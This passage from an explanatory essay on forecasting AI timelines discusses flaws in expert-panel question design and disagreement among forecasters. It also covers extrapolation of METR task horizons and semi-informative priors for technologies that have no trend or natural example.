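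The panel's earlier questions also had problems. In 2025 the institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, and asked panelists what share of the panel would later pick each description as the best match. *A major flaw* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that even the slow scenario was close to AGI. The answers are also easy to misread. Someone certain that progress will be moderate may still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid, so a predicted share of 20% isn't a 20% probability that progress will be rapid. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its report after critics pointed out such an error.

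Experts still disagree substantively when the wording is the same. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts comes from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey of eight AI forecasters and ten superforecasters that looked for the source of such differences. The survey asked participants to suppose that AI had reached particular results and predict the consequences, because people who accept the same measurement still disagree about what it implies.

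METR's task horizons are an example of this. If the 80% horizon is four hours and doubles every four months, it will pass a year of work after nine doublings, or three years. In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut the horizon he thought necessary for automating coding from three years of work to one, and that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, nine doublings take two years. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say that people strongly disagree about how much the growth will speed up, and that it isn't clear whether a task horizon of any finite length would be enough to automate coding. If no finite length is enough, the trend can't be used to predict a date.

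Forecasters can also agree about future benchmark scores but disagree about what those scores show. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, who at one point had a median date for AGI of about 2031, with Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is several decades away. They differ mainly over how well benchmarks measure progress towards AGI. Erdil also co-wrote the Mechanize essay arguing that full automation is inevitable, so he is very confident that it will arrive but expects it late.

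Past accuracy doesn't yet show which forecasters are right. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to surpass humans by 2030 predicted benchmarks about as well as those who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions barely correlated with views about long-term risks. A fairer test will be the tournament's question about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts 9%.

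### Technologies without a trend or a natural example

AI has a measurable trend and a natural example, the human brain, while many other technologies have neither. A commenter on Open Philanthropy's *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* suggests that Davidson's method should apply equally to mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality or accurate forecasts more than ten years ahead. The same arithmetic works for these, but without a natural example the forecaster has to take more seriously the possibility that they can't be achieved.

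Davidson's central estimate starts with a 10% probability that AGI is impossible. A forecaster might start with 50% for accurate ten-year forecasting, because it has no natural example, and use the same first-trial probability of 1/300 for both. After seventy years of failure, the probability of impossibility rises to 12% for AGI and 55% for ten-year forecasting. The chance of success in the next twenty years is then about 4.5% for AGI and 2.3% for ten-year forecasting, so the lack of a natural example halves the estimate. There is also no trend toward accurate ten-year forecasting, so nothing short of success is likely to raise its estimate much.

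A trend can make up for a missing natural example. Nothing in nature resembles a microchip, but for decades engineers predicted quite accurately how many transistors would fit on one. When there is neither a trend nor a natural example, the best starting point is usually to predict no change, which will be right until something changes. Forecasters find this hard to accept. In the 2022 tournament, experts expected machines to be removing 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and superforecasters expected 320,000. The actual figure was 10,000.
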